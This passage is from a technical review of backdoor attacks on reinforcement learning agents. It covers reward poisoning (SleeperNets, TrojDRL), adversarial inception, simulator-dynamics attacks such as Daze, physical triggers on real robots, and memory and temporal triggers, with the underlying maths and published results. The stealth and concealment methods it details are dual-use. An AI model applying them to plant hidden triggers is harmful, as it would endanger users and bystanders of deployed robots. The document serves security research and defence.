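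The other MDP shows what can go wrong with large rewards. In this detour task, a fast route to the finish passes through one state and a slow route passes through two. The finish gives a reward r, so the fast route is better, because the agent gets r sooner. Now suppose each state on the way has the trigger with probability β, and the agent has learned to take the target action there. Each such state is worth an extra βc on average, and the slow route has one more of them. The detour pays when

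βc > (1 − γ)r.

If c equals r, this becomes γ > 1 − β, the condition Rathbun and colleagues derive. The agent then takes the slow route even in episodes where no trigger appears, and its owner may notice. With γ = 0.99 and c equal to r, this happens only if more than 1% of states have the trigger. At TrojDRL's rate of 0.025%, c would have to be more than 40 times r.

An attacker who uses a fixed reward therefore needs a c large enough to offset the later loss but too small to make triggered states worth seeking out. Some tasks may have no such value. The later loss also differs from state to state, so a reward large enough for the state with the largest loss will be too large for most others. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that no single fixed reward worked in all their tests.

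Some attacks still use fixed rewards. *TooBadRL* (2025), a paper mainly about choosing better triggers, replaces the reward for the target action with a high preset value, such as the largest reward seen during an initial period of training. This keeps the reward on the task's usual scale, but its size doesn't depend on how much the agent could lose by taking that action in a given state. The attack also doesn't penalize other actions, which keep their original rewards.

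### Subtracting the future

In dynamic reward poisoning, the approach behind the SleeperNets attack, the attacker calculates the reward for each triggered step from what follows it. If the agent takes action a in a triggered state and moves to state s′, it receives

R′ = 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′),

where 1[a = a⁺] is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other. When the agent works out its return, it adds γV(s′) for the future, and the two terms cancel. Only the 1 or the 0 remains. Averaged over the agent's choices, this gives

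V(δ(s)) = π(a⁺ | δ(s)).

The value of a triggered state equals the probability that the robot takes the target action there. At the triggered junction, the attacker gives a right turn a reward of −4.05 on average, which cancels the 4.05 from later rewards, so a right turn is worth 0. A left turn, the target action, has no later rewards to cancel, so it gets a reward of 1 and is worth 1. If the robot turns left one time in five, the triggered junction has a value of 0.2.

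The long-term problem has become a one-step problem, much like classification, in which the target action scores 1 and every other action scores 0. But the agent still has to try the target action before it can receive the 1, while a classifier is given the right answer with every poisoned example.

The attacker also has to correct the reward for the step before the trigger. An ordinary junction is worth 5.64 to the robot, but a triggered one is worth at most 1, so the robot would learn to avoid the corridor that leads there. The attacker keeps the corridor at its normal value by adding the discounted difference to the reward for entering the triggered junction. If that junction is worth 0.2, the correction is 0.9 × (5.64 − 0.2), or about 4.9. The same correction fixes the detour task, because the robot no longer gains from visiting an extra triggered state.

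Rathbun and colleagues prove that with both changes, every policy has the same value in ordinary states as it would in the original task. It follows that the best policy in the tampered MDP always takes the target action in triggered states and is also optimal for the original task in ordinary states. Attack success and stealth, which they call competing objectives, therefore no longer conflict.

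The proof depends on several assumptions:

- No triggered state ever occurs naturally, although Rathbun and colleagues expect the attack to tolerate rare exceptions.
- Each triggered state corresponds to exactly one ordinary state. A patch that covered up the only visible difference between two states would violate this.
- The learning algorithm finds the best policy. The theorem concerns what is optimal in the tampered task, and it gives no guarantee that a neural network will get there in the training time available.
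- The attacker knows the value of every state under the agent's current policy. In practice the attacker estimates it from the recorded episode, which requires outer-loop tampering. The future cancels exactly if the agent also learns from complete recorded returns, and only roughly if it relies on a network's estimates.
- Tampered rewards can be any size. The more an agent can earn later, the more the attacker has to subtract, and Rathbun and colleagues name this as the attack's main limitation.

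### Results without reward limits

Rathbun and colleagues compared SleeperNets with two attacks that use fixed rewards, TrojDRL and BadRL. They used the weaker form of TrojDRL, which can't force the agent's actions. BadRL adds the trigger only in states where the target action would do the most harm, and they tested it with a hand-made trigger instead of its usual optimised one. These restrictions make the comparison mostly about how each attack tampers with experience, but they leave out features that might have helped TrojDRL and BadRL.

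The agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm. The table gives each attack's success rate, averaged over three training runs, for whichever of two reward sizes worked better for that attack. Brackets show the benign return as a percentage of a clean agent's, capped at 100%.

| Environment | Target action | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
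| Highway Merge (simulated driving) | Merge right | 100% (99.0%) | 57.2% (91.4%) | 0.2% (100%) |
| Safety Car (simulated robot) | Accelerate | 100% (96.5%) | 86.7% (81.3%) | 70.6% (83.6%) |
| Bitcoin trading | Bet fully on a falling price | 100% (100%) | 97.5% (100%) | 38.8% (100%) |
| Car Racing | Turn right | 100% (97.0%) | 73.0% (26.6%) | 44.1% (98.1%) |
| Breakout | Move right | 100% (100%) | 99.8% (97.7%) | 99.3% (84.4%) |
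| Q*bert | Move right | 100% (100%) | 98.4% (100%) | 47.2% (100%) |

TrojDRL's results in Car Racing match the dilemma in the two small MDPs. With the smaller reward, the agent earned 96.2% of a clean agent's return, but the attack succeeded only 18.1% of the time. With the larger reward, the attack succeeded 73.0% of the time, but the return fell to 26.6% of a clean agent's. The success rate varied widely between training runs, so the exact figures are unreliable.

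The later loss also helps explain which tasks were easy. In the trading task, the agent can reverse a bad position the next day, so one forced trade risks only a day's price change, and every attack except BadRL did well. In Highway Merge, a badly timed move to the right can cause a collision. BadRL did worst there, probably because it targets the states in which the later loss is greatest. Such states are also rare in Highway Merge, so BadRL had few chances to add the trigger. In supervised learning, the danger of misreading a stop sign doesn't make it harder to teach a classifier to do so, because that danger plays no part in the classifier's training.

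The results are limited evidence for subtracting future reward, because SleeperNets often succeeded without it. Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack with the subtraction switched off. In Car Racing, its success rate fell from at least 97% to about 23%, so the subtraction was essential there. In Breakout, Safety Car and the trading task, the attack still succeeded at least 99.9% of the time. In Highway Merge, only settings without the subtraction reached 100%, although the subtraction helped when the tampered rewards were smaller.

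The gap between 100% and 57.2% in Highway Merge must therefore have another cause, and Rathbun and colleagues credit outer-loop tampering. Even without the subtraction, SleeperNets adds the trigger after the agent has acted and corrects the reward for the preceding step, but they didn't test these two features separately. SleeperNets passed 95% success with 0.25% of steps altered. TrojDRL needed ten times as many to pass 90%, and the agent's ordinary return dropped by 11%.

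The guarantee has not carried over to continuous actions. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* adapted both attacks to simulated robots by making the tampered reward depend on the distance between the agent's action and the target action. With 1% of steps altered, SleeperNets succeeded between 0% and 7.5% of the time on three robots, and TrojDRL between 20% and 66%. TrojDRL also reduced the ordinary return of one robot, Half Cheetah, from 1,736 to 604. The adaptations were simple and made for comparison with a new attack, so a better design might succeed more often. But even a tampered reward that is correct in principle can fail if the agent rarely gets close enough to the target action to learn from it.

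### When rewards have limits

Most tasks have a lowest possible reward, L, and a highest, U. An attacker has good reason to stay within this range, since a developer can easily detect or clip any reward outside it. The most the attacker can then do by tampering with rewards is to give the target action U and every other action L. The agent will prefer the target action only if taking it loses less than U − L in later reward.

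In the warehouse, genuine rewards run from 0 to 10 and the later loss is 4.05, so the attacker could still succeed. The attacker would fail in an example from the inception paper by Rathbun and colleagues. There, the target action ends the episode, while the honest action leads to a state, "Prosper", that gives a reward of 1 per step. With γ = 0.9, the honest action is worth 9 and the target action at most 1. Dynamic reward poisoning would give the honest action a reward of −9 to cancel its future rewards. Clipping changes the −9 to 0, so the honest action is still worth 9.

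The reward limits L and U become more restrictive as the agent looks further ahead. Two immediate rewards can differ by at most U − L, but the discounted totals of later rewards that follow two actions can differ by up to γ/(1 − γ) times as much. That factor is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 99 when γ is 0.99.

The effect of limiting rewards depends on the range allowed. Kiourti and colleagues kept their rewards of +1 and −1 within what they took to be the normal range. Rathbun and colleagues allow only rewards between the lowest and highest genuine ones observed so far, which in Q*bert are 0 and 1. This stricter rule changes TrojDRL's penalty from −1 to 0, so the difference in reward between the target action and the others shrinks from 2 to 1.

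### Crediting the target action with another action's results

Adversarial inception avoids the limits by changing what appears to follow the target action. In the tampered MDP, taking the target action in a triggered state leads wherever the best available action would have led. In the Prosper example, the target action now earns the same 9 as the honest action plus an immediate reward of 1, for a total of 10, and no reward falls outside the range. When γ is 0.99, the totals are 100 and 99. The advantage is still only 1, but the target action is better for any discount factor.

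*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a paper on defending the software that controls mobile networks, describes the attack as corrupting credit assignment, the process by which a learning algorithm determines which earlier actions led to a later reward. The attacker causes the algorithm to credit the target action with rewards that a different action earned.

In Q-Incept, the practical version of the attack, the attacker needs to know which actions turned out well, so they train a separate network on the agent's ordinary experience to estimate the value of each action. The attacker is more likely to poison steps where the agent did much better or much worse than expected. On the good steps, they add the trigger and replace the recorded action with the target action. On the bad steps, they add the trigger but leave the action unchanged, so that the agent associates ignoring the trigger with poor results.

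This is close to the BadNets attack, which also adds a trigger to a genuine example and replaces the recorded answer. Much of the difficulty with delayed reward disappears once an attacker can treat the recorded action as a label. The attacker still needs examples with good outcomes and a way to recognise them, which poisoning image data does not require.

Rathbun and colleagues prove the same two guarantees for adversarial inception as for SleeperNets, but with limited rewards: the target action is the best choice in every triggered state, and the best policy for ordinary states does not change. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the best action in each state and balances the rewards around each triggered step. Q-Incept, the version they tested, only estimates the best action. It also gives the highest or lowest reward seen so far, because this worked better in tests, and corrects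 the preceding reward only as far as the limits allow. The theorem therefore supports the idea behind the attack more than it supports Q-Incept.

### Results with reward limits

Rathbun and colleagues tested Q-Incept, SleeperNets and TrojDRL on PPO agents in seven environments, with the same reward limits for all three attacks. The table shows attack success rates averaged over five training runs, at the higher of the two poisoning rates they tried in each environment.

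| Environment | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| CAGE-2 (defending a computer network) | 1% | 93.2% | 0.06% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

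The Frogger result somewhat exaggerates the gap. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, Q-Incept succeeded 89.5% of the time and SleeperNets 45.9%. SleeperNets did worse than this with three times as much tampering, which Rathbun and colleagues report but do not explain. In CAGE-2, Q-Incept's success rose sharply with the poisoning rate, from about 30% with 0.5% of steps altered to 93.2% with 1% and 100% with 1.5%.

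The clearest test of why Q-Incept works also comes from CAGE-2. When Rathbun and colleagues kept the attack's choice of steps and its tampered rewards but left the recorded actions unchanged, its success rate stayed below 5%. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from crediting the target action with another action's results.

The attacks generally did worse in environments where the target action reduces later reward more. In Breakout, the target action is to stand still, which a player can often do for several steps without losing anything, and all three attacks succeeded. In Safety Car, the car accelerates weakly, so a single wrong push does little harm. In Frogger, one step down at the wrong moment can end the attempt immediately, and the attacks that relied on rewards alone did badly.

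Rathbun and colleagues suggest three reasons why Highway Merge was so difficult. All its rewards are positive, so an attacker cannot punish the agent for ignoring the trigger. A crash ends the episode, so an agent that takes the target action can lose all the reward it would have earned afterwards. Agents also learn the task very quickly, which gives the attacker little time.

The short training run seems to have hindered Q-Incept a great deal, because the attacker's network has to learn which actions are good while the agent is training. When the researchers gave the attacker a pre-trained network, average success in Highway Merge rose from 61.6% to 93.4%. An attacker who could practise on the same task would therefore find the attack much easier. The short run also makes the 10% poisoning rate look more extreme than it was. That rate amounts to about 10,000 of 100,000 steps, fewer than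 the 30,000 that 0.3% amounts to in Frogger's 10 million steps.

The reasons for CAGE-2's resistance are less clear. Rathbun and colleagues suspect that it is resistant because many actions are available and because the target action, doing nothing, is a poor choice in every state. They also suggest that developers might be able to design tasks to weaken backdoors. Their results support this for attacks that only tamper with rewards, but even Highway Merge offered little protection against an attacker who can rewrite recorded actions and already has good value estimates.

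### Why the same attack gets different scores

Published success rates for SleeperNets range from 0% to 100% in the same environment. In Highway Merge, it succeeded every time with 0.5% of steps altered and no limits on rewards, but only 1.5% of the time with limits, even with 10% of steps altered. In Frogger, Rathbun and colleagues report 100% success without limits in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. Their earlier paper on inception reports 0% with limits, for the same game, target action, learning algorithm and poisoning rate. TrojDRL's success rate in Frogger changed almost as much, from 95.7% without limits to 4.4% with them.

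Researchers also use the same names for different attacks. *ORAN-DEFEND* tests its defence against adapted versions of TrojDRL, SleeperNets, BadRL and Q-Incept. The original TrojDRL replaces the genuine reward, but the adapted version adds a bonus or penalty to it. The adapted SleeperNets mixes that rule with two preset values, one for the target action and one for any other, and unlike the original, it does not subtract the agent's expected future reward. Results for this version are therefore evidence about static reward poisoning, the method SleeperNets was designed to replace.

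## Environment dynamics: tampering with what happens next

Attackers who change rewards or recorded actions need access to the victim's training program, which a simulator's developer usually lacks. MuJoCo and PyBullet, two physics simulators common in robotics, only receive the agent's action and return the next state. The user's code then computes the reward. A malicious developer can't see or change that reward but does control the environment dynamics, which determine which rewards the agent can reach.

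In the warehouse example, a left turn at the junction is worth 4, and a right turn is worth 6.05 on average because the delivery point is free half the time. Suppose the simulator blocks the delivery point after every right turn. The user's code correctly gives 0 for the failed delivery, so a right turn is now worth 2 and the robot learns to turn left. Blocking about three deliveries in four would be enough to make it do so. Every reward is genuine, so a range check would find nothing wrong.

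Image classifiers have no dynamics, because the network's answer to one image has no effect on the next image. The nearest equivalent is a label-consistent attack, in which the attacker supplies altered images but leaves their labels correct. That attacker can't respond to what the network does. An attacker who controls the simulator can, because the simulator receives every action before it returns the next state. An opponent in a game has similar power, so the SCAB attack of Liu and colleagues, in which the opponent loses on purpose, also works through the dynamics. Tampering of this kind makes a backdoor harder to detect, because the rewards look normal, and easier to plant for an attacker who has no other access to the training run.

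### Earlier theory of environment poisoning

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, studied an attacker who changes the rewards or dynamics of a task until the attacker's chosen policy becomes the best one. Because the attack has no trigger, it is policy replacement rather than a backdoor.

The attacker has to make the target policy beat every other policy by some margin. With 100 states and two actions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 other policies. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that it is enough for the target policy to beat the 100 policies that differ from it in a single state.

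They also found that changing the dynamics is a weaker attack than changing the rewards. An attacker who can set rewards freely always succeeds. An attacker who can change only the dynamics may fail, for example when every state gives the same reward, because then it doesn't matter where the agent goes. In a test task with four states in a row, no change to the dynamics could give the target policy a margin above 0.85, while changes to the rewards worked at every margin they tried.

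Rakhsha and colleagues' method for tampering with dynamics changes only the outcomes of actions that the target policy wouldn't take. It finds the state with the lowest value and makes those actions more likely to lead there, just as right turns in the tampered warehouse lead to a blocked delivery point. The attacker has to intervene only when the agent departs from the target policy. This happens less often as the agent learns, so the average tampering per step falls towards zero. When the attack could also change what followed the target actions, total tampering grew in proportion to training time.

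Later that year, an extended version of the work, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), showed that changing rewards and dynamics together can take the attacker less effort than changing only one. It also gave cases where dynamics are the more natural target. In stock control, for instance, market supply and demand determine the next state, and an outsider may be able to influence both.

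All these results assume the attacker knows every reward and transition probability in the task, but the developer of a general-purpose simulator doesn't even know which task the user will set.

### Loss of control as a punishment

*Beware Untrusted Simulators*, by Rathbun and colleagues, describes an attack called Daze. The attacker can't identify the worst state to send the agent to, so Daze makes the agent act at random, which is bad in almost any task.

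The tampered simulator occasionally shows the agent a triggered state. If the agent takes any action other than the target action, it enters what Rathbun and colleagues call a dazed state, in which the simulator ignores the agent's choices and carries out random actions for several steps. If the agent takes the target action, the simulator shows it the same state without the trigger and lets it choose again, instead of carrying out the target action.

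Suppose the warehouse robot has learned to turn right at ordinary junctions, and the target action is a left turn. If it ignores the trigger, the simulator picks a direction at random, which is worth (6.05 + 4) / 2, or about 5.03, on average. If it chooses left, the simulator shows it an ordinary junction instead of carrying out the turn, so it turns right and gets 6.05. The robot therefore learns to choose left whenever it sees the trigger, because this avoids the random turn. In a real warehouse, the left turn is carried out, and the robot gets 4.

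During training, the agent never learns what the target action does in a triggered state. Daze therefore has much the same effect as adversarial inception, but without editing any records.

Attacks on rewards did worst in tasks where a wrong action loses a lot of later reward. Daze should do well in these tasks, because acting at random loses the agent the most reward there, and the harm done by the target action doesn't affect the agent's training.

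In the version that Rathbun and colleagues tested, obeying the trigger brings somewhat less reward, because choosing again uses up a step and all later rewards are multiplied by the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9 and no reward for the idle step, the warehouse robot's return from obeying is about 5.45 instead of 6.05. That is still more than 5.03, but the gap is less than half as large.

For continuous actions, the simulator takes control away from the agent for longer the further its action is from the target. This graded punishment lets the agent approach the target gradually instead of having to hit it by chance. Reward attacks on continuous tasks can grade their rewards in the same way, but the adapted versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets did so with much less success.

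### When random action is no worse

Daze depends on the agent losing something when it acts at random. Rathbun and colleagues call a policy "reasonable" if, in every state, it does better than a random action followed by that same policy:

V(s; π) > the average of Q(s, a) over all actions a.

A warehouse robot that turns right four times out of five passes this test at the junction, where its value is 5.64 and the average over both turns is about 5.03. A robot that turns each way half the time fails because its value equals its average over both turns. The formal assumption is that for any policy that fails the test in at least one state, some reasonable policy has a higher value in every state.

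Taken literally, this assumption excludes rather more than the "small class of pathological MDPs" that Rathbun and colleagues say it does. Suppose both corridors at the junction lead to the same place and give the same reward. No policy can then do better there than turning at random, so no policy for the whole task counts as reasonable. One such junction breaks the assumption, however much the robot's choices matter elsewhere. The assumption still holds if only some of the actions are equally good. If the robot could also drive into a wall, for a return of 0, acting at random would be worse than either turn.

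They consider the case of two equally long routes and argue that the attack should still work, because the agent will probably still be out of control when it reaches a state where its choices matter. Suppose both corridors end at a second fork, where one way gives a reward of 10 and the other gives 0. If the robot loses control only at the junction, it loses no reward by ignoring the trigger. If the loss of control lasts until the fork, the robot goes the wrong way half the time, which lowers its reward by 5 on average, or 4.5 after discounting back to the junction.

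The attack's success therefore depends partly on how long the agent stays out of control. In the MDP that Rathbun and colleagues analyse, this period ends at random, so it always has some chance of lasting until the fork. In the version they tested, its length depends only on how far the action was from the target, so it could end too early. Their results for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, fit this account. Daze's success rate rose from between 25% and 40% with the shortest periods, depending on how often the trigger appeared, to between 86% and 98% with the longest.

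The assumption also fails in tasks where random behaviour is the best strategy, such as rock-paper-scissors against a skilled opponent, but few people train robots for such tasks.

### Two guarantees

Under this assumption, Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems about the tampered MDP:

- **Attack success:** every optimal policy takes the target action in every triggered state.
- **Attack stealth:** every optimal policy is also optimal for the original task in ordinary states.

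The argument for the first theorem compares obeying the trigger with ignoring it. An agent that obeys continues as though the trigger had never appeared, so it can earn as much as in the original task. If it sometimes ignores the trigger, it sometimes acts at random, and by assumption some other policy does better. For continuous actions, any action within a set distance of the target counts as a success.

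The second theorem follows almost directly from the fact that an agent that always obeys never loses control. For that agent, the tampered task is the same as the original one, so the best way to behave in ordinary states is unchanged.

SleeperNets has the same two guarantees as Daze, but Daze needs neither known state values nor unlimited rewards. For both attacks, the theorems describe only the best policy, which a neural network may not find. The practical version of Daze also differs from the MDP in the proof because it has an extra step for obeying and a fixed length for each spell, so the evidence that it works comes from experiments.

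### Results in simulation

Rathbun and colleagues tested Daze on agents trained with PPO, the algorithm used in most of the earlier comparisons. The table gives averages over five training runs. "Dazed steps" are those on which the agent had lost control, and they are in addition to the triggered steps.

| Task | Triggered steps | Dazed steps | Attack success rate | Benign return | Clean agent's return |
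|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 1% | 2.0% | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 1% | 0.3% | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 1% | 0.19% | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 0.12% | 99.3% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 0.23% | 99.9% | 480 | 380 |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 0.18% | 99.4% | 592 | 629 |
| Breakout | 0.3% | 0.19% | 97.6% | 466 | 477 |

The first three tasks use simulated robots in MuJoCo. The target action pushes every motor to the same extreme, which makes the robot fall over or stop moving. Rathbun and colleagues report that Daze caused no drop in benign return. Half Cheetah's average fell by 6%, but training runs without an attack varied by about as much.

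The poisoning rate of 1% understates the tampering. In Half Cheetah, the agent lacked control for another 2% of steps, so the simulator interfered with about 3% of steps in total. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge this and say that raising the poisoning rate did not help the rival attacks.

More triggers did not always make Daze more effective either. In Hopper, with the longest spells, raising the share of triggered steps from 0.5% to 2% reduced attack success from 98% to 86%. It also lowered the benign return from 2,441 to 1,408, a drop that a user would probably notice.

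In the Atari games, Daze roughly matched attacks that could set rewards to any value. Q-Incept and SleeperNets succeeded at least 99% of the time in all four games, and TrojDRL between 88% and 99%. Daze would compare more favourably if rewards had to stay in their normal range, because that limit weakens SleeperNets and TrojDRL but can't affect Daze, which never sets rewards.

Rathbun and colleagues overstate the results when they say that Daze also "greatly out-performs" the other attacks in average benign return. Its lead over SleeperNets in Frogger was about 3 points out of 480, and two of the three rivals had higher returns in Breakout. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

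The attack also worked with two other learning algorithms. With TD3, which is designed for continuous actions, it succeeded between 99.5% and 100% of the time on the three simulated robots. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that TD3 quickly learns to avoid actions that lead to a dazed state because it evaluates an action partly by the estimated value of the next state. PPO has to learn this from the returns of whole sequences of steps, which vary more.

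With DQN, an algorithm for discrete actions, Daze succeeded 96.5% of the time in Q*bert but only 74.1% in Breakout, at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. Daze also did worst in Breakout with PPO. A few random moves in Breakout often do no harm, so these results fit the theory, although two games are too few to confirm it.

The MuJoCo tests did not test triggers that were blurred, hidden or too far away. Their trigger was an extra number attached to the agent's observation, so it was always either present or absent.

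### From simulation to real robots

Rathbun and colleagues also trained two agents that see through a depth camera, which records distances instead of colours. In the first task, a small wheeled Turtlebot had to wait at an intersection until another robot had crossed. In the second, a larger Fetch robot had to carry a ball on a plate to a table three metres away. The trigger was a small object hanging in the robot's view. The target action was "accelerate" for the Turtlebot and a sharp left turn at speed for the Fetch.

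In simulation, Daze succeeded 92.3% of the time at the intersection and 93.2% of the time in the delivery task. Its agents' benign returns were 95% and 89% of a clean agent's, respectively. SleeperNets succeeded more often at the intersection, 99.8% of the time, but its agents earned only two thirds of the normal return.

The agents then ran on real robots. Without the trigger, the Turtlebot waited and crossed safely, and the Fetch delivered the ball. With the trigger, the Turtlebot drove into the other robot. In one run, it began to stop but carried on after seeing the trigger. The Fetch spun to the left, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

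This shows that the backdoor can still work after the move from simulation to real robots, but not how often it does. The results table lists the two tasks under "Real World Environments", but its success rates come from simulation. The evidence from the real robots is videos, plus speed measurements from two runs of each task. The rooms also made the move easier than most workplaces would, because they were nearly the same size as their simulated versions and had flat walls that hid everything in the background.

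Rathbun and colleagues describe these tests as the first example of a reinforcement learning backdoor transferring to real robots. Their preprint appeared in February 2026. A month earlier, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had reported attacks on a real TurtleBot3, a similar small wheeled robot, in *Diffusion-Guided Backdoor Attacks in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*. The claim to be first is therefore wrong by date of publication, but the two teams were probably working at the same time, since Rathbun and colleagues' paper also went through peer review for ICLR 2026.

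### What a real camera does to a trigger

The formal definition of a triggered state, δ(s), assumes that the trigger alters each state in a fixed way. A physical attacker has less control because the agent observes the state only through its sensors, a condition known as partial observability. The attacker can place an object in the room, but how it looks to the agent depends on the robot's distance from it, the camera angle and the lighting. The same trigger therefore produces many different observations, some of which may not activate the backdoor.

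Huang and colleagues studied this with a printed patch on the floor. Their robot had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles, using a colour camera and a laser scanner that measures distances. The patch changes only the camera image. The laser still detects the obstacle ahead, so for the attack to work, the agent has to follow the trigger despite laser readings that show it should turn away.

The robot's control software can also change the agent's chosen action before it reaches the wheels, by limiting speed, smoothing out sudden changes and braking before a collision. Huang and colleagues call the resulting loss of effect "attenuation", and they count an attack as successful only if the robot visibly carries out the target behaviour, such as turning, stopping fully or driving straight at an obstacle.

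The DGBA attack trains the agent on many versions of the patch. An image generator varies the patch's appearance, and further changes imitate different distances, viewing angles, lighting and wear. The attack adds the patch at the training steps that most influence what the agent learns.

The table shows results on the real robot for agents trained with PPO and with TRPO, a related algorithm. All the attacks altered 5% of training steps and simulated distance, angle and lighting in the same way.

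| Attack | PPO: reached goal without trigger | PPO: attack success rate | TRPO: reached goal without trigger | TRPO: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

Huang and colleagues then removed parts of DGBA to see which ones mattered. When they used a single fixed patch instead of generated ones, the attack's success rate with PPO fell from 83.5% to 43.4%. When they stopped simulating distance, angle and lighting, it fell to 56.7%. The agent's ordinary performance hardly changed in either case. A backdoor can therefore fail about half the time because the trigger doesn't look right in the camera image.

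The case for attenuation is weaker. The control software was on in every real-world test, so the results don't separate its effect from the camera's. The older attacks may also have scored low because the robot takes continuous commands. The adapted versions of SleeperNets and TrojDRL did badly with continuous actions even in simulation, where there was no control software. Collision avoidance is also unlikely to block some of the target behaviours, such as a full stop. One published sequence of photographs shows the robot driving into an obstacle with the safety software running, so the software did not always prevent collisions.

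DGBA also requires more access than Huang and colleagues suggest. They say that the attacker can alter only a small share of the training data and can't change the reward function. But on triggered steps, their training procedure pushes the policy directly towards the target action, whereas an ordinary learning algorithm would follow the rewards. Only someone who runs the training could do this. In effect, the target action serves as a label, as in an attack on a classifier.

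The physical world constrains attackers even when they have labels to change. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) covers robot arms that learn by copying demonstrations. The attacker adds an object to an unused part of the workspace and alters the recorded movement so that the task fails. The altered movement must be one the arm can perform, whereas a false image label can name any class.

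### What the attack costs the attacker

The developer of a malicious simulator has to model the physics accurately, because users will reject an agent that fails on the real robot. The developer then has to persuade people to adopt the simulator. Supplying a tampered dataset or a finished model takes much less work.

The developer also has to choose the trigger and the target action before knowing which robot the agent will control. Rathbun and colleagues describe Daze as universal, and its method of punishment does work across very different tasks, but the attack's effect on a given robot is harder to predict. On both of their real robots, the target action set two commands to their maximum. On the Turtlebot, these commands set the speeds of the left and right wheels, so it drove straight ahead. On the Fetch, they set forward speed and turning speed, so it spun to the left.

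The same applies to the trigger. A developer who doesn't know whether users will fit a colour camera, a depth camera or only a laser scanner can't prepare a trigger that all these sensors will detect. Both teams built their simulations to match the sensors on their own robots. Neither measured how often a backdoor planted through the dynamics works on a real robot, and nobody has tested one on a robot the attacker didn't know in advance. The risk looks greatest where a simulator comes with a model of a particular robot, because the developer then knows its sensors and commands.

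Finally, users may find the tampering by reading the simulator's code, since the attack has to check the agent's actions against a target and sometimes replace them. Rathbun and colleagues therefore recommend simulators whose code users can inspect. They add that inspection can miss an attack, partly because developers often add random disturbances to simulators for legitimate reasons, and an attacker could hide the tampering among them. Testing the agent in the same simulator wouldn't rule out tampering either, since the user has no clean environment for comparison.

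The source code may also differ from the program that runs. Symantec's *Fast16* analyses a sabotage tool whose oldest parts date from around 2005 and which researchers first described publicly in April 2026. The tool altered installed programs as the computer read them from disk, so a review of their source code would have found nothing. Its targets included LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, two packages for simulating physical processes. The tool was unrelated to reinforcement learning, but it shows that somebody has already thought simulators worth tampering with.

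## Triggers and damage that extend over many steps

Most of the triggers described so far fit into one observation, so checking each observation separately could in principle find them. But because an agent acts over time, an attacker can also spread the trigger over several observations, or show it once and have it take effect after it has gone. Such triggers make a backdoor harder to detect. The damage may also be harder to bound, because it can continue after the trigger disappears.

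### A signal that the agent remembers

Many agents see only part of their surroundings, so they need a memory. Developers often give them a recurrent network, which keeps a set of numbers, updates them at every step and uses them with the current observation to choose an action. A common type is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which learns what to keep and what to discard.

Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, used this memory to make a trigger affect an agent's behaviour after the trigger had disappeared. Their agent had to cross a grid with holes in it while seeing only the squares next to it. The user wanted it to reach the top right of the grid, but the attacker wanted it to go to the top left. A coloured patch that appeared in its view for a single step redirected it for the rest of the episode. They planted the backdoor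 by training the agent on a mix of ordinary episodes and episodes in which the patch appeared at a random step and the rewards from then on favoured the attacker's destination.

The agent only has to remember whether the patch has appeared, but it must do so until the episode ends. A check on every frame would still detect the patch in the one frame that contains it. A spot check would probably miss it, and an investigator who studied the frames in which the agent went the wrong way would find nothing unusual. The attack also doesn't fit the usual definition of a triggered state well, because once the patch has gone, the environment is back in an ordinary state and only the agent's memory is different.

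On a 19 × 19 grid with 38 holes, slightly larger than the training grid, the backdoored agent reached the user's destination in 93.7% of runs without the trigger, compared with 95.2% for a clean agent. With the trigger, it reached the attacker's destination in 92.3% of runs. Yang and colleagues found some values in the agent's memory that shifted when the trigger appeared and stayed shifted. Changing these values by hand switched the agent's destination without affecting its ability to avoid holes.

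Memory also made the backdoor less reliable. In an empty 23 × 23 grid, larger than any it had trained on, the agent went to the attacker's destination without a trigger. The same memory values had drifted out of their normal range after about 23 steps of ordinary movement. A user who tested the agent on that grid would have noticed this behavior. In a small 7 × 7 grid with seven holes, the trigger worked only 54.9% of the time, perhaps because the memory had not settled when the patch appeared.

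Yang and colleagues also describe a delayed version, in which the agent sees the trigger but doesn't change its behaviour until a critical decision later. This would be much harder to investigate, because nothing would link the failure to its cause. They tested only the immediate version.

### A pattern across several observations

When the trigger is a remembered signal, at least one frame looks wrong. *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a trigger with no such frame. The agent assigns computing jobs to ten machines in a simulated cloud service, and the trigger is a relationship between the sizes of four to six successive jobs, such as a rise of a certain amount followed by a fall. The attacker must control the training run to plant the backdoor, but an ordinary customer could activate it by submitting jobs of the right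 sizes.

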